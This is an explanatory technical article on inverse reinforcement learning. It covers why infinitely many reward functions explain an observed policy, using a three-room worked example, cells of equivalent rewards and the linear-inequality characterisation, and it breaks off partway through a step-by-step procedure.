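# Why inverse reinforcement learning has infinitely many solutions, and what a linear reward model does to the solution set

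## The problem: inferring a reward from observed behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring which reward function an agent is maximising from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward function, which gives each situation a numerical score, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total. IRL starts with the behaviour, such as a taxi driver's, and tries to recover the scores. Infinitely many reward functions fit any behaviour equally well, and much of the theory of IRL is about describing this set of functions and finding assumptions that make it smaller.

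### Markov decision processes

Most work on IRL models the agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). A state s is a full description of the agent's situation at one moment, and an action a is something the agent can do there. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. This probability doesn't depend on earlier states or actions, which is what "Markov" means. The reward is a number r(s) for each state (a state-only reward) or r(s, a) for each state and action (a state-action reward). With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now.

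A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) with which the agent takes action a in state s. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. The value function V^π is the discounted sum of rewards that an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows π:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s

The action value Q^π is the same sum for an agent that takes action a first and follows π from then on:

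Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′), summing over s′

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. V and Q without a superscript stand for the values under an optimal policy, and they satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

This equation has exactly one solution. Applying the right-hand side to any two guesses for V shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size, so repeating the step makes both converge to the same V. In the forward direction, the reward therefore uniquely determines V and Q, and the optimal actions in a state are the ones with the largest Q.

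### Running the problem backwards

In the inverse problem, we know the agent's behaviour instead of the reward r. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the problem as an MDP without its reward, together with either the policy of the observed agent (the demonstrator) or a set of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). The task is to find the reward that best explains the policy or trajectories. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) describes the usual data as a fixed log of states, actions and next states, and the missing reward column makes the problem "inverse".

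Theoretical work on uniqueness mostly assumes that the observer knows the whole policy, as if the log were infinitely long. This separates uncertainty about the policy, which a longer log would resolve, from a second difficulty. Even an observer who knows the policy perfectly faces many candidate rewards, and watching longer in the same environment can't narrow them down.

Stuart Russell posed the problem under its present name in 1998. Ng and Russell (2000) formalised it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms for choosing a reward from it. Two of the algorithms take the entire policy as known, and the third works from a finite set of trajectories. Ng and Russell wanted to find out what natural systems such as animals are optimising, and to supply rewards from which artificial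 agents could learn skilled behaviour.

Economists had already worked on much the same problem. In 1973, Daniel McFadden inferred people's preferences from single choices among a few options, and in 1987 John Rust extended the method to sequences of choices in which each one affects the next. The resulting field is called dynamic discrete choice. In control theory, Rudolf Kalman had studied an inverse problem in 1964 for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), co-written by the same John Rust, compares the economic and machine-learning traditions and finds that they use closely related mathematics for different aims. Economists mainly want to predict what people would do under a tax or rule that does not exist yet, whereas machine-learning researchers mainly want to train agents from expert demonstrations.

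Copying the demonstrator's policy, usually called imitation learning, requires no theory of what the demonstrator wants. The standard reason to infer a reward instead, which Arora and Doshi credit to Russell, is that a reward transfers to new circumstances better than a policy does. A small change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a copied policy useless, and there is no straightforward way to repair it. Someone who has the reward can solve the MDP again with the new transition probabilities.

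A study of the Danish car market by Gillingham and colleagues (2022), which Rawat and Rust describe, illustrates this advantage. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has hardly varied, so there was almost no record of how Danes behave when cars are cheap. The economists estimated buyers' preferences from behaviour under the high tax and then computed what the same buyers would do under other rates, whereas a model that copied the observed behaviour could only have reproduced what people bought under the high tax. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

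If the environment will stay the same, however, the reward may be unnecessary. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. The reward itself is therefore useful mainly when the environment changes, or when the preferences are of interest for their own sake, as when an economist measures welfare. In a changed environment, it matters which candidate reward one has recovered, because two rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well can lead to different behaviour in the new environment.

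Abbeel and Ng also assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and much of the later literature does the same. A feature is a number that describes a state or a state-action pair, such as the distance to a goal. With features φ₁, …, φₖ, the reward is r(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a). The linear reward class contains all rewards of this form for a fixed list of features, so only the weights w₁, …, wₖ are unknown. How far this narrows the set of possible rewards depends on the features.

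### Two kinds of demonstrator

Working out which rewards fit a policy requires an assumption about how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions. The simplest is that the demonstrator is exactly optimal, so it only takes actions with the largest Q-value available in each state. An observer who sees it take action a in state s therefore learns that Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, b) for every other action b, but not how large the difference is.

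Real data rarely look like the choices of an exactly optimal agent. People in the same observed state do different things, which an optimal agent can do only when those actions are equally good. A model with a single best action in each state gives every other action probability zero, so observing one of them even once refutes the model.

The usual repair is the soft-optimal demonstrator, which maximises the reward plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus is the entropy of its choice, H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), which is zero when the agent always does the same thing and greatest when all its actions are equally likely. A weight σ sets the size of the bonus, and the agent maximises the expected discounted sum of r + σH. In each state this comes down to choosing probabilities q(a) that make

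Σ q(a) Q(s, a) + σH(q)

as large as possible, where Q now includes the bonuses the agent will collect later. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must gain nothing, so Q(s, a) − σ log q(a) has to be the same number for every action. Solving for q(a) gives the softmax rule:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ), summing over all actions b

Better actions are more probable and none has probability zero. As σ falls towards zero the agent approaches exact optimality, and as σ grows it approaches uniform randomness. Taking the ratio of two probabilities and then the logarithm turns the rule round:

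σ log( π(a | s) / π(b | s) ) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

This is an equation, whereas the exactly optimal demonstrator gave only an inequality. An observer who knows σ can calculate how much better one action is than another from their frequencies, so the set of rewards that fit is much smaller. However, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the reward remains only partly identifiable in a single environment.

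Rawat and Rust ask why an agent would care about the entropy of its own choices, since the motive is obscure from an economist's standpoint. Dynamic discrete choice is an alternative model in which the agent is exactly optimal, but its reward for each action includes a random component that the agent can see and the observer cannot. This component is drawn afresh at every step from a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided. Kang proves that when these hidden components have mean zero and a scale that matches the entropy weight, the two models lead to the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution of observed trajectories. Observed states and actions therefore can't distinguish the two models, and we don't need to choose between them to work out which rewards fit the behaviour.

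The softmax form is a stronger assumption, since it comes from giving the hidden components a Gumbel distribution. Economists favour that distribution largely because it gives closed-form formulas, and Rawat and Rust call it restrictive. If the hidden components had some other distribution, the same frequencies would imply different margins between actions. Some demonstrators fit neither model, such as several people of uneven skill performing one task. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) handle that case in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* by specifying how far short of optimal each person falls. This gives one linear constraint on the reward per person, and they keep the rewards that satisfy all the constraints.

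### Three rooms

A small example illustrates most of what follows. An agent lives in three rooms, A, B and C. At each step it collects the reward of its current room, r(A), r(B) or r(C), and then chooses any room for the next step, including the one it is in. The move always succeeds. The states are the rooms, an action is the choice of next room, and the discount factor is 0.9.

The Bellman equation for this world is

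V(room) = r(room) + 0.9 × max{ V(A), V(B), V(C) }

The second term is a constant K, because the agent has the same three options in every room. Then V(room) = r(room) + K, so the room with the highest reward also has the highest value, and the best move from any room is to go there. If the highest reward is m, the highest value M satisfies M = m + 0.9M, so M = 10m and K = 0.9M = 9m.

Suppose the rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B and C. Then V(A) = 10 and V(B) = V(C) = 9. An agent in B has Q = 0.9 × 10 = 9 for moving to A and Q = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for staying or moving to C, a difference of 0.9. In general, the advantage of choosing room a over room b is 0.9 × (r(a) − r(b)). The factor is 0.9 because the chosen room's reward arrives one step later.

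The first demonstrator always chooses A, which is optimal under any reward that makes A at least as good as both B and C.

The second demonstrator is noisy. Whichever room it is in, it chooses A with probability 0.7, B with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.1. If it were exactly optimal, it would enter all three rooms only if they tied, which requires r(A) = r(B) = r(C). Equal rewards are consistent with its behaviour but don't explain why it visits A seven times as often as C. The soft-optimal model explains these frequencies better. With σ = 1, the setting used throughout, V(room) is again r(room) plus a constant (which now includes the future entropy bonuses, also the same from every room), so the probability of choosing a room is proportional to exp(0.9 × r(room)).

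The two models respond differently to a change in reward. When the rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0, a soft-optimal agent chooses A about 55 per cent of the time and B and C about 22 per cent each. If the reward of A rises to 2, it chooses A about 75 per cent of the time. An exactly optimal agent chooses A every time in both cases. An observer of the first demonstrator therefore cannot learn whether A is slightly or much better than B, or which of B and C the agent would prefer if A were closed. The second demonstrator chooses B twice as often as C, so under the soft-optimal model r(B) is higher than r(C), and the ratio of the two probabilities determines how much higher.

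## Why there is always a solution and never only one

Many rewards explain the demonstrator who always goes to room A. More generally, in any MDP with finitely many states and actions where the agent's run doesn't end early, every policy is optimal under infinitely many rewards. The short proof assumes an exactly optimal demonstrator, and soft-optimal demonstrators are discussed only where the argument changes.

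### Every reward has an optimal policy

Take any reward r, with the V and Q that it determines. Since the agent has finitely many actions, at least one of them has the largest Q in each state. Let π be a policy that always takes such an action. Then

V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)

and this is also the equation that defines the value of π, so V^π = V.

No other policy does better. Let π′ be any policy, and let d be the largest amount, over all states, by which its value exceeds V. The value of π′ in a state s is the average, over its actions, of the reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Replacing the next state's value with V lowers this average by at most γd, and the result can't exceed V(s), which is the maximum of the same quantity over actions. So the value of π′ exceeds V by at most γd in every state, including the one where it exceeds V by d. This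 means d ≤ γd, and because γ is less than 1, d can't be positive.

A policy loses value in state s if it sometimes takes an action whose Q is below the maximum there. The optimal policies are therefore exactly those that, in every state s, choose only from O(s), the set of actions with the highest Q. If O(s) contains two actions, a policy can take either one or choose between them at random and still be optimal.

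### Cells

For a fixed environment and discount factor, two rewards belong to the same cell if they have the same set of optimal policies. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines equivalent rewards this way. Each reward has one set of optimal policies and so belongs to exactly one cell, which means the cells partition the space of rewards.

There are only finitely many cells, because the sets O(s) determine which policies are optimal and each O(s) is a non-empty set of actions. That allows at most 2^|A| − 1 possibilities per state, where |A| is the number of actions. State-action rewards can produce every combination. If the reward is 0 for actions in O(s) and −1 for the others, the agent's best total is 0, which it gets only by always choosing actions in those sets. The three rooms, with three actions in each, therefore give 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 cells if the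 reward may depend on the action. Rewards that depend only on the state produce far fewer combinations.

### Every policy has an explanation

The zero reward is a solution for any observed policy, since no policy can earn more than zero. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this solution degenerate and of no practical use, because it makes every other policy optimal as well.

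If the reward may depend on the action, a more informative explanation is always available. Suppose the observed policy is deterministic, and let the reward be 1 whenever the agent takes the demonstrated action and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the demonstrated policy has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 from every state. This is the maximum, and a policy that deviates in some state has a lower return from that state, so the demonstrated policy is the only optimal one. This reward restates the behaviour and gives no insight into the agent's motives, but it is enough to prove that a solution exists.

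When the observed policy is random, we can give reward 1 to every action it sometimes takes and 0 to all others. The policy is then optimal, but it can't be the only optimal policy, since always taking one of those actions is just as good. For a soft-optimal demonstrator that gives every action positive probability, the reward r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) is a solution. The expected reward in each state is then −σH, which cancels the entropy bonus. Every state therefore has value zero, so Q(s, a) = σ log π(a | s), and the softmax rule returns the observed probabilities.

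The zero reward can't explain the noisy demonstrator's choices, so the case for infinitely many solutions needs a better argument. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that researchers often present IRL as hopeless because a constant reward explains any behaviour. This is true of an exactly optimal agent, but a soft-optimal agent with a constant reward maximises entropy alone. In the three rooms, it would choose each room a third of the time, whereas the noisy demonstrator chooses them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

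### Rescaling and shifting a reward

Multiplying every reward by a positive number α and adding a constant c leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Under any policy, the constant adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to the agent's total. Every policy's value therefore changes from V to αV + c/(1 − γ), and the ranking of policies in each state stays the same. For example, doubling the rewards 1, 0 and 0 and adding 5 gives 7, 5 and 5. The value of room A rises from 10 to 70, and going to A is still the best move.

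If a reward r lies in a cell, r + c lies in the same cell for every real number c, so each cell contains uncountably many rewards. A policy's solution set contains at least one whole cell, so it is infinite too. The proof uses shifts as well as scaling because multiplying the zero reward by α just gives the zero reward again.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) regard this part of the ambiguity as superficial. Adding c gives the agent the same extra reward whatever it does, and multiplying by α only changes the units. They convert every non-constant state-only reward to a standard form with minimum 0 and maximum 1, so that 1, 2, 3, 4 becomes 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1. They prove that two such rewards have the same standard form exactly when they lead to the same optimal policies in every environment with those states.

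The rewards in a cell need to agree in only one environment, so they may differ in substance. The rewards 1, 0.5, 0 and 1, 0, 0.5 for A, B and C are already in standard form, and both make A the unique best room. If someone closed A, an agent with the first reward would go to B and an agent with the second would go to C. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity experimental because a suitable second environment would remove it, but no experiment can reveal the units of an agent's reward.

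For a soft-optimal agent, shifting the reward still doesn't change the policy, because it raises Q equally for all actions. Scaling the reward changes how often the agent chooses each action, but the shifts alone make the solution set infinite. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) illustrates this non-uniqueness numerically in a world of ten states and five actions, with an entropy weight of 1. The computation starts from the complete policy and the exact transition probabilities, so sampling error can't explain the non-uniqueness.

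Rewards in one cell are interchangeable for an agent that has already found its best policy, but not necessarily for an algorithm that is still learning. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that some reward changes preserve the whole ranking of policies but speed up learning, and so change which policy an algorithm has reached after a fixed number of improvement steps.

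### When the agent can leave

The argument for constant shifts assumed that the agent's run never ends. If the run ends after T steps, a shift of c adds c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the total. This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged when T is the same for all of them, but it can change the ranking when the agent's choices affect T.

Suppose each of the three rooms has an exit, after which the agent receives no more rewards. With rewards of 1, 0 and 0, the agent goes to A and stays forever. If we subtract 2 from each reward, giving −1, −2 and −2, staying in A forever is worth −10, while leaving A at the first opportunity is worth −1. The agent now leaves at once from any room. A constant reward now also affects behavior, since the agent stays if every reward is 1 and leaves if every reward is −1.

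*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) treats a constant shift in reward as a special case of potential shaping, with the same potential in every state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) requires the potential to be zero in terminal states, where the run is over and the reward is zero, so the potential can't be a non-zero constant if such states exist.

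Exits can even produce a unique solution. If an agent sometimes chooses each of A, B, C and the exit in every room, it is exactly optimal only if all four choices are equally good. Leaving is worth 0, so being in each room must also be worth 0, and with state-only rewards this means r(A) = r(B) = r(C) = 0. The zero reward is therefore the only solution, though it would also fit any other behaviour. If the reward may depend on the action, there are again infinitely many solutions, because potential shaping can still vary the potentials of the three rooms.

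### Two shortcuts that fail

To partition the rewards, we have to group them by their full set of optimal policies. People sometimes shorten the argument by grouping them by "the" optimal policy, but those groups overlap because a reward can have several optimal policies. In the original three rooms, without exits, the rewards 1, 1 and 0 make both "always go to A" and "always go to B" optimal, so this reward would belong to both groups. The solution set of one observed policy is the union of all cells in the partition whose optimal policies include it.

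The shortcut is valid for rewards that have only one optimal policy. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) therefore splits the space of state-action rewards into those with a unique optimal policy and those with several. A randomly drawn state-action reward will almost never have several, because a tie requires two Q-values to be exactly equal, but people who write rewards by hand don't draw them at random. For example, a reward given only at a goal makes every shortest route to the goal optimal. With state-only rewards, two doors that lead to the same room always tie.

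Counting policies and rewards proves that some deterministic policy is optimal under infinitely many rewards, but not that every policy is. The proof uses the facts that there are finitely many deterministic policies and infinitely many rewards, and that every reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy.

The gap in the counting argument shows up if we keep only Amin and Singh's standard forms for the three rooms, which are the rewards with minimum 0 and maximum 1, plus the zero reward. This class is still infinite, and infinitely many of its rewards explain "always go to A". But only the zero reward explains "stay where you are", since an agent that is content to stay in each room must find all three equally good. Every solution set in the full space is infinite because of the shifts, not the counting argument, which applies equally to this smaller class. Counting also doesn't help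 with soft-optimal demonstrators, which have infinitely many possible policies.

### Counting the three rooms

A deterministic policy assigns a next room to each of the three rooms, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 deterministic policies. With state-only rewards, the best move is always to a room with the highest reward, so the set of rooms tied for highest determines which policies are optimal. The seven cells correspond to the seven possible sets: A alone, B alone, C alone, each of the three pairs, and all three rooms.

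A policy is optimal when every room it chooses is among the best. The 27 policies fall into three groups by how many different rooms they choose.

| Rooms the policy chooses | Number of policies | Rewards that explain it | Cells in its solution set | Dimension of the solution set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, such as "always go to A" | 3 | r(A) ≥ r(B) and r(A) ≥ r(C) | 4 | 3 |
| Two, such as A and B | 18 | r(A) = r(B) ≥ r(C) | 2 | 2 |
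| Three, such as "stay where you are" | 6 | r(A) = r(B) = r(C) | 1 | 1 |

The policy "always go to A" is optimal in the four cells where the best rooms are A alone, A and B, A and C, or all three. "Stay where you are" is optimal only in the cell where all three rooms have equal rewards, and those rewards make all 27 policies optimal. If an agent follows this policy, an observer can infer that the rewards are equal, provided the agent is optimal and its reward depends only on the state, but this doesn't help predict the agent's next move.

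Komanduru and Honorio sort IRL problems with state-only rewards in a similar way. In their most favourable regime, infinitely many rewards explain the policy even after we disregard scale, and some of them make it strictly better than any alternative. "Always go to A" falls in this regime. In an intermediate regime, non-zero rewards explain the policy, but only by making it tie with alternatives, as with the policies that choose two rooms. They warn that a small error in the estimated transition probabilities can move such a problem into another regime, and that only infinitely many samples would show for certain which regime it is in.

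The remaining regime is defined as the policies that no non-zero reward explains. Taken literally, it is empty, because a constant reward of 1 is non-zero and makes every policy optimal in this setting. If we read "non-zero" as "non-constant", the regime includes policies such as "stay where you are".

### Measuring the ambiguity

The solution sets in the table are a line, a half-plane and a solid region of three-dimensional space. All three have the same cardinality, because the points of a line can be paired one-to-one with those of the whole space. Knowing that infinitely many rewards fit therefore rules out a unique solution, but it doesn't distinguish a demonstrator who has narrowed the rewards down to a common constant from one who has shown only that A ranks first. To compare the solution sets, we need their dimension or volume.

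The dimension of a solution set is the number of independent directions in which a reward can change and still fit. For "stay where you are" there is one, which is adding the same constant to every reward. For "always go to A" there are three, because starting from 1, 0 and 0 we can change each number separately by a small amount. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses dimension to measure a related ambiguity. Suppose we knew the expected return of every policy from a given distribution of starting states, which is much more than we could learn from any demonstration. With |S| states, the state-action rewards that fit would still form a flat space of |S| − 1 dimensions. For the three rooms, that space is a plane.

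*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) represents a policy by its discounted visit counts, one for each state-action pair. For example, an agent that starts in A and always chooses A has a count of 10 for staying in A and 0 for everything else. The expected return is the sum of each count times its reward. Because this sum is linear in the reward, a policy that is optimal under two rewards is also optimal under their sum and under any weighted average of them. So if two different rewards explain a policy, the infinitely many rewards on the line segment between them do too. The solution set is therefore a convex cone, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its members and every positive multiple of each member.

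We can compare solution sets of full dimension by volume. Reward space has infinite volume, so we can define a set's share of it only relative to a bounded region or a probability distribution. Suppose we draw r(A), r(B) and r(C) independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each room is equally likely to have the highest reward, and ties have probability zero, so the solution set of "always go to A" has a share of one third. The half-planes and the line have a share of zero.

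A policy that is strictly best under one reward always has a positive share, because it remains strictly best when the reward changes slightly. If the rewards start at 1, 0 and 0, we can change each by any amount less than 0.5 and A remains the best room. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves more generally that an option that is strictly optimal for some reward is strictly optimal with positive probability under any distribution of rewards that covers a full box of values. The size of the share depends on the distribution, and we can't tell from the demonstrator's behaviour which distribution to use.

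Both measures also depend on the class of rewards. If the reward can also depend on the action, the space of rewards for the three rooms has nine dimensions instead of three. A reward of 1 for each demonstrated action makes "stay where you are" strictly best, so the solution set for that behavior has all nine dimensions. With state-only rewards, the solution set for the same behavior is only a line.

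### Comparing sources of data

Partitions also let us compare kinds of evidence without measuring anything. Skalse and colleagues treat a source of data as a function f that maps the true reward r to what the observer would see with unlimited data. Rewards with the same f(r) form a group, and no amount of data from that source can tell them apart. If f(r) is the set of all optimal policies for r, the groups are the cells.

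Suppose any two rewards that give the same data from a source f also give the same data from a source g. Then the partition for f refines the partition for g, meaning that each group for f lies inside a group for g. Skalse and colleagues say that f is no more ambiguous than g when this holds. In the three rooms, a soft-optimal demonstrator's frequencies determine the differences between the state-only rewards, so each group is a line of rewards that differ by a constant. Rewards on one line have the same best rooms. The partition into lines therefore refines the seven cells, and the soft-optimal demonstrator is more informative.

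The same test applies to what we want to do with the recovered reward, such as computing an optimal policy for the same environment. Ambiguity in the data is harmless if all the rewards that the data can't distinguish give the same result. Frequencies from a soft-optimal agent pass this test when the aim is to compute optimal policies. The test fails in the opposite direction, when we observe an optimal policy and want to predict a soft-optimal agent's frequencies, because the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 2, 0, 0 have the same optimal policy but lead to different frequencies.

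When several actions are optimal, the reward alone doesn't determine which optimal policy we will see. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* addresses this by considering a demonstrator that takes every optimal action with positive probability. Such a policy carries the same information as the set of all optimal policies. If we know that the demonstrator behaves this way and we see it always go to A, we can conclude that A is strictly best, which reduces the solution set from four cells to one.

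Skalse and colleagues also use refinement to show that error-free rankings of trajectories, which might look like better data than demonstrations, can be insufficient for computing an optimal policy when transitions are random. A judge who always correctly names the trajectory with the higher total reward gives the same answers whether three outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 0 or 3, 1 and 0. But suppose an agent must choose between the middle outcome and a coin toss between the other two. The toss is worth 1.5 on average, so the agent should refuse it if the middle outcome is worth 2 and accept it if the middle outcome is worth 1. A judge who makes more errors when the totals are closer provides more information, because the error rate reveals the size of the difference.

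Some sources are incomparable, meaning that each separates rewards that the other can't. For example, one source might reveal only which of the three rooms are best, and another only which are worst. Knowing the best rooms isn't enough to tell 1, 0.5, 0 from 1, 0, 0.5, and knowing the worst isn't enough to tell 1, 0.5, 0 from 0.5, 1, 0. Each source alone divides the rewards into seven groups, while the two together divide them into thirteen, one for each complete ranking of the rooms, including ties. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two incomparable sources always leaves less ambiguity than either one alone, but they add that within a single environment most of the usual sources leave much the same things undetermined.

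All of this assumes that f is correct. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the relation between human preferences and human behaviour is far more complicated than any of the standard models. If the demonstrator doesn't choose according to f, the group of rewards that matches the data may not contain the true reward, however fine the partition is.

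## Computing every reward that explains an exactly optimal policy

In the three-room example, we could find each solution set by asking which room is best. This doesn't work when moves are random or some rooms are several steps apart. For any MDP with finitely many states and actions, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives a system of linear inequalities whose solutions are all the state-only rewards for which a known policy is optimal.

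### From the Bellman equation to linear inequalities

The states are numbered from 1 to n, and the reward is a column vector R with one entry per state. For each action a, row i of the n × n matrix P_a lists the probabilities of moving from state i to each state when the agent takes action a. The matrix P_π holds the transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy, so its row i equals row i of P_a, where a is the action the demonstrator takes in state i. Each row of these matrices sums to 1.

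The demonstrator's values satisfy V^π = R + γP_π V^π. If I is the identity matrix, which leaves any column unchanged, we can rearrange this to (I − γP_π)V^π = R and solve it:

V^π = (I − γP_π)^(-1) R

The inverse exists because it equals the sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, whose terms shrink towards zero. Entry (i, j) of P_πᵗ is the probability that a demonstrator starting in state i is in state j after t steps. Entry (i, j) of the inverse is therefore the expected discounted number of visits to j, and V^π(i) is the sum of these numbers over all j, each multiplied by the reward of j.

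The policy is optimal exactly when Q^π(s, π(s)) ≥ Q^π(s, a) for every state s and action a. If all these inequalities hold, V^π satisfies the Bellman equation, whose only solution is the optimal value. If one fails, the demonstrator could do better by switching to action a in that state. Both sides contain the reward of the current state, R(s), which the agent collects whatever it does next. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, spells out how this term cancels, leaving P_π V^π ≥ P_a V^π. Substituting the formula for V^π gives the condition:

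(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every other action a

The ≥ applies to each of the n entries separately. Everything to the left of R depends only on the environment and the policy, so the condition is linear in the unknown rewards. If the reward depended on the action, it would no longer cancel, and the inequalities would need extra terms.

With n states and k actions, there are n(k − 1) inequalities, one for each state and alternative action. A grid of 400 squares with five actions has 1,600 inequalities in 400 unknowns, which is a small problem for modern software. Cevher (2020) still names the number of constraints as an obstacle in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and it becomes one when there are too many states to list.

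Each inequality restricts the reward to a half-space whose flat boundary passes through the zero reward. The solution set is the intersection of finitely many of these half-spaces, so it is a polyhedral cone, a convex cone with finitely many flat faces. On a face, the demonstrated action ties with an alternative. If every inequality is strict, the demonstrated policy is the only optimal one.

For a demonstrator that randomises, *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the condition in terms of an action's advantage, which is its Q-value minus the value of the policy in that state. Actions that the demonstrator sometimes takes must have an advantage of zero, and all others an advantage of zero or less. Each additional action the demonstrator uses therefore turns an inequality into an equation.

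### The inequalities for three rooms

For the demonstrator who always goes to A, every row of P_π is (1, 0, 0). The inverse matrix contains these discounted visit counts:

| Starting room | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 1 |

To compare going to A with going to B, we subtract the row for B from the row for A. The result is (1, −1, 0), which means r(A) ≥ r(B). Subtracting the row for C instead gives (1, 0, −1), which means r(A) ≥ r(C). The agent has the same options in every room, so the six inequalities reduce to these two.

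For any discount factor γ, the rows for A and B are (1/(1 − γ), 0, 0) and (γ/(1 − γ), 1, 0), so their difference is still (1, −1, 0). An agent that goes to B by mistake spends one step there and then returns to A, so the mistake only swaps one visit to A for one visit to B.

The cancellation depends on the layout. Suppose a wall closes the door between A and C, so that anyone going from one to the other must pass through B. The demonstrator stays in A, goes from B to A, and goes from C to B. The row for C is now (8.1, 0.9, 1), and comparing B with C as the next room after C gives

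0.9 r(A) + 0.1 r(B) ≥ r(C)

If r(A) = 1 and r(B) = 0, the reward of C can be at most 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.5, the limit would fall to 0.5, because a less patient agent needs a stronger reason to leave C and cross an unrewarding room. An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor will therefore compute the wrong cone.

### Points, hyperplanes and three regimes

Komanduru and Honorio gave these inequalities a geometric form. For state i and alternative action a, they treat the coefficients as a point F_ai in n-dimensional space:

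F_ai = row i of (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1)

The inequality is then F_ai · R ≥ 0, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Each non-zero reward R defines a hyperplane through the origin, the set of points x with x · R = 0. The reward explains the policy if all the points F_ai lie on this hyperplane or on its positive side. Whether such a hyperplane exists depends on where the origin lies relative to the convex hull of the points, which is the smallest convex shape containing them all.

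Komanduru and Honorio's three regimes correspond to three positions of the origin relative to the hull. The origin is outside the hull in the favourable regime and on its boundary in the intermediate regime, where the policy always ties with an alternative. It is in the interior in the third regime, which is empty because of constant rewards.

The coefficients show why the origin is never in the interior. The discounted visits from any starting state form a row that adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the table above. Each F_ai is a difference between two averages of such rows, so its entries add up to zero. Every F_ai is therefore orthogonal to the constant vector (1, 1, …, 1), and a constant reward satisfies every inequality with equality. All the points lie in a flat space of n − 1 dimensions, which has no interior in n dimensions. Komanduru and Honorio note that the rows of a transition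 matrix add up to 1, but they don't draw this conclusion. Their theorem that a non-zero explanation exists exactly when a suitable hyperplane exists is correct, but both always exist.

We can repair the classification by removing constants. We keep only rewards whose entries sum to zero, and check whether the origin is inside the hull within the (n − 1)-dimensional subspace they form.

| Position of the origin in the flat space | Rewards that explain the policy | Example |
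|---|---|---|
| Inside the hull | Constant rewards only | "Stay where you are" |
| On the edge of the hull | Some non-constant rewards, always with a tie | Stay in A, stay in B, go from C to A |
| Outside the hull | Some rewards that make the policy strictly best | "Always go to A" |

The visit matrix for the policy "stay where you are" has 10 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so the six points are (10, −10, 0), (10, 0, −10) and the four other arrangements of 10, −10 and 0. They form a flat hexagon centred on the origin. The origin is inside the hexagon within its plane, so only constant rewards explain the policy. In three dimensions, however, the hexagon has no interior, so the original definitions would put this policy on the boundary, together with policies that give some information about the agent's preferences.

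Removing constants also changes the number of distinct solutions when the origin is outside the hull. With two states, the space that remains is a line, so every strict explanation gives the same state the higher reward, and the reward is unique up to a constant shift and positive scale. With three or more states, there are infinitely many rewards that differ by more than shift and scale.

### A procedure for finding the solution set

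An observer can compute the solution set in four steps.

1. Estimate the transitions. The estimate of p(s′ | s, a) is the fraction of times that action a in state s led to s′. The demonstrator's log isn't enough for this, because an exactly optimal agent with a single best action in each state never shows where the alternatives lead. Komanduru and Honorio used separate trajectories in which the agent chose its actions uniformly at random and started from random states. A map or simulator would also do.

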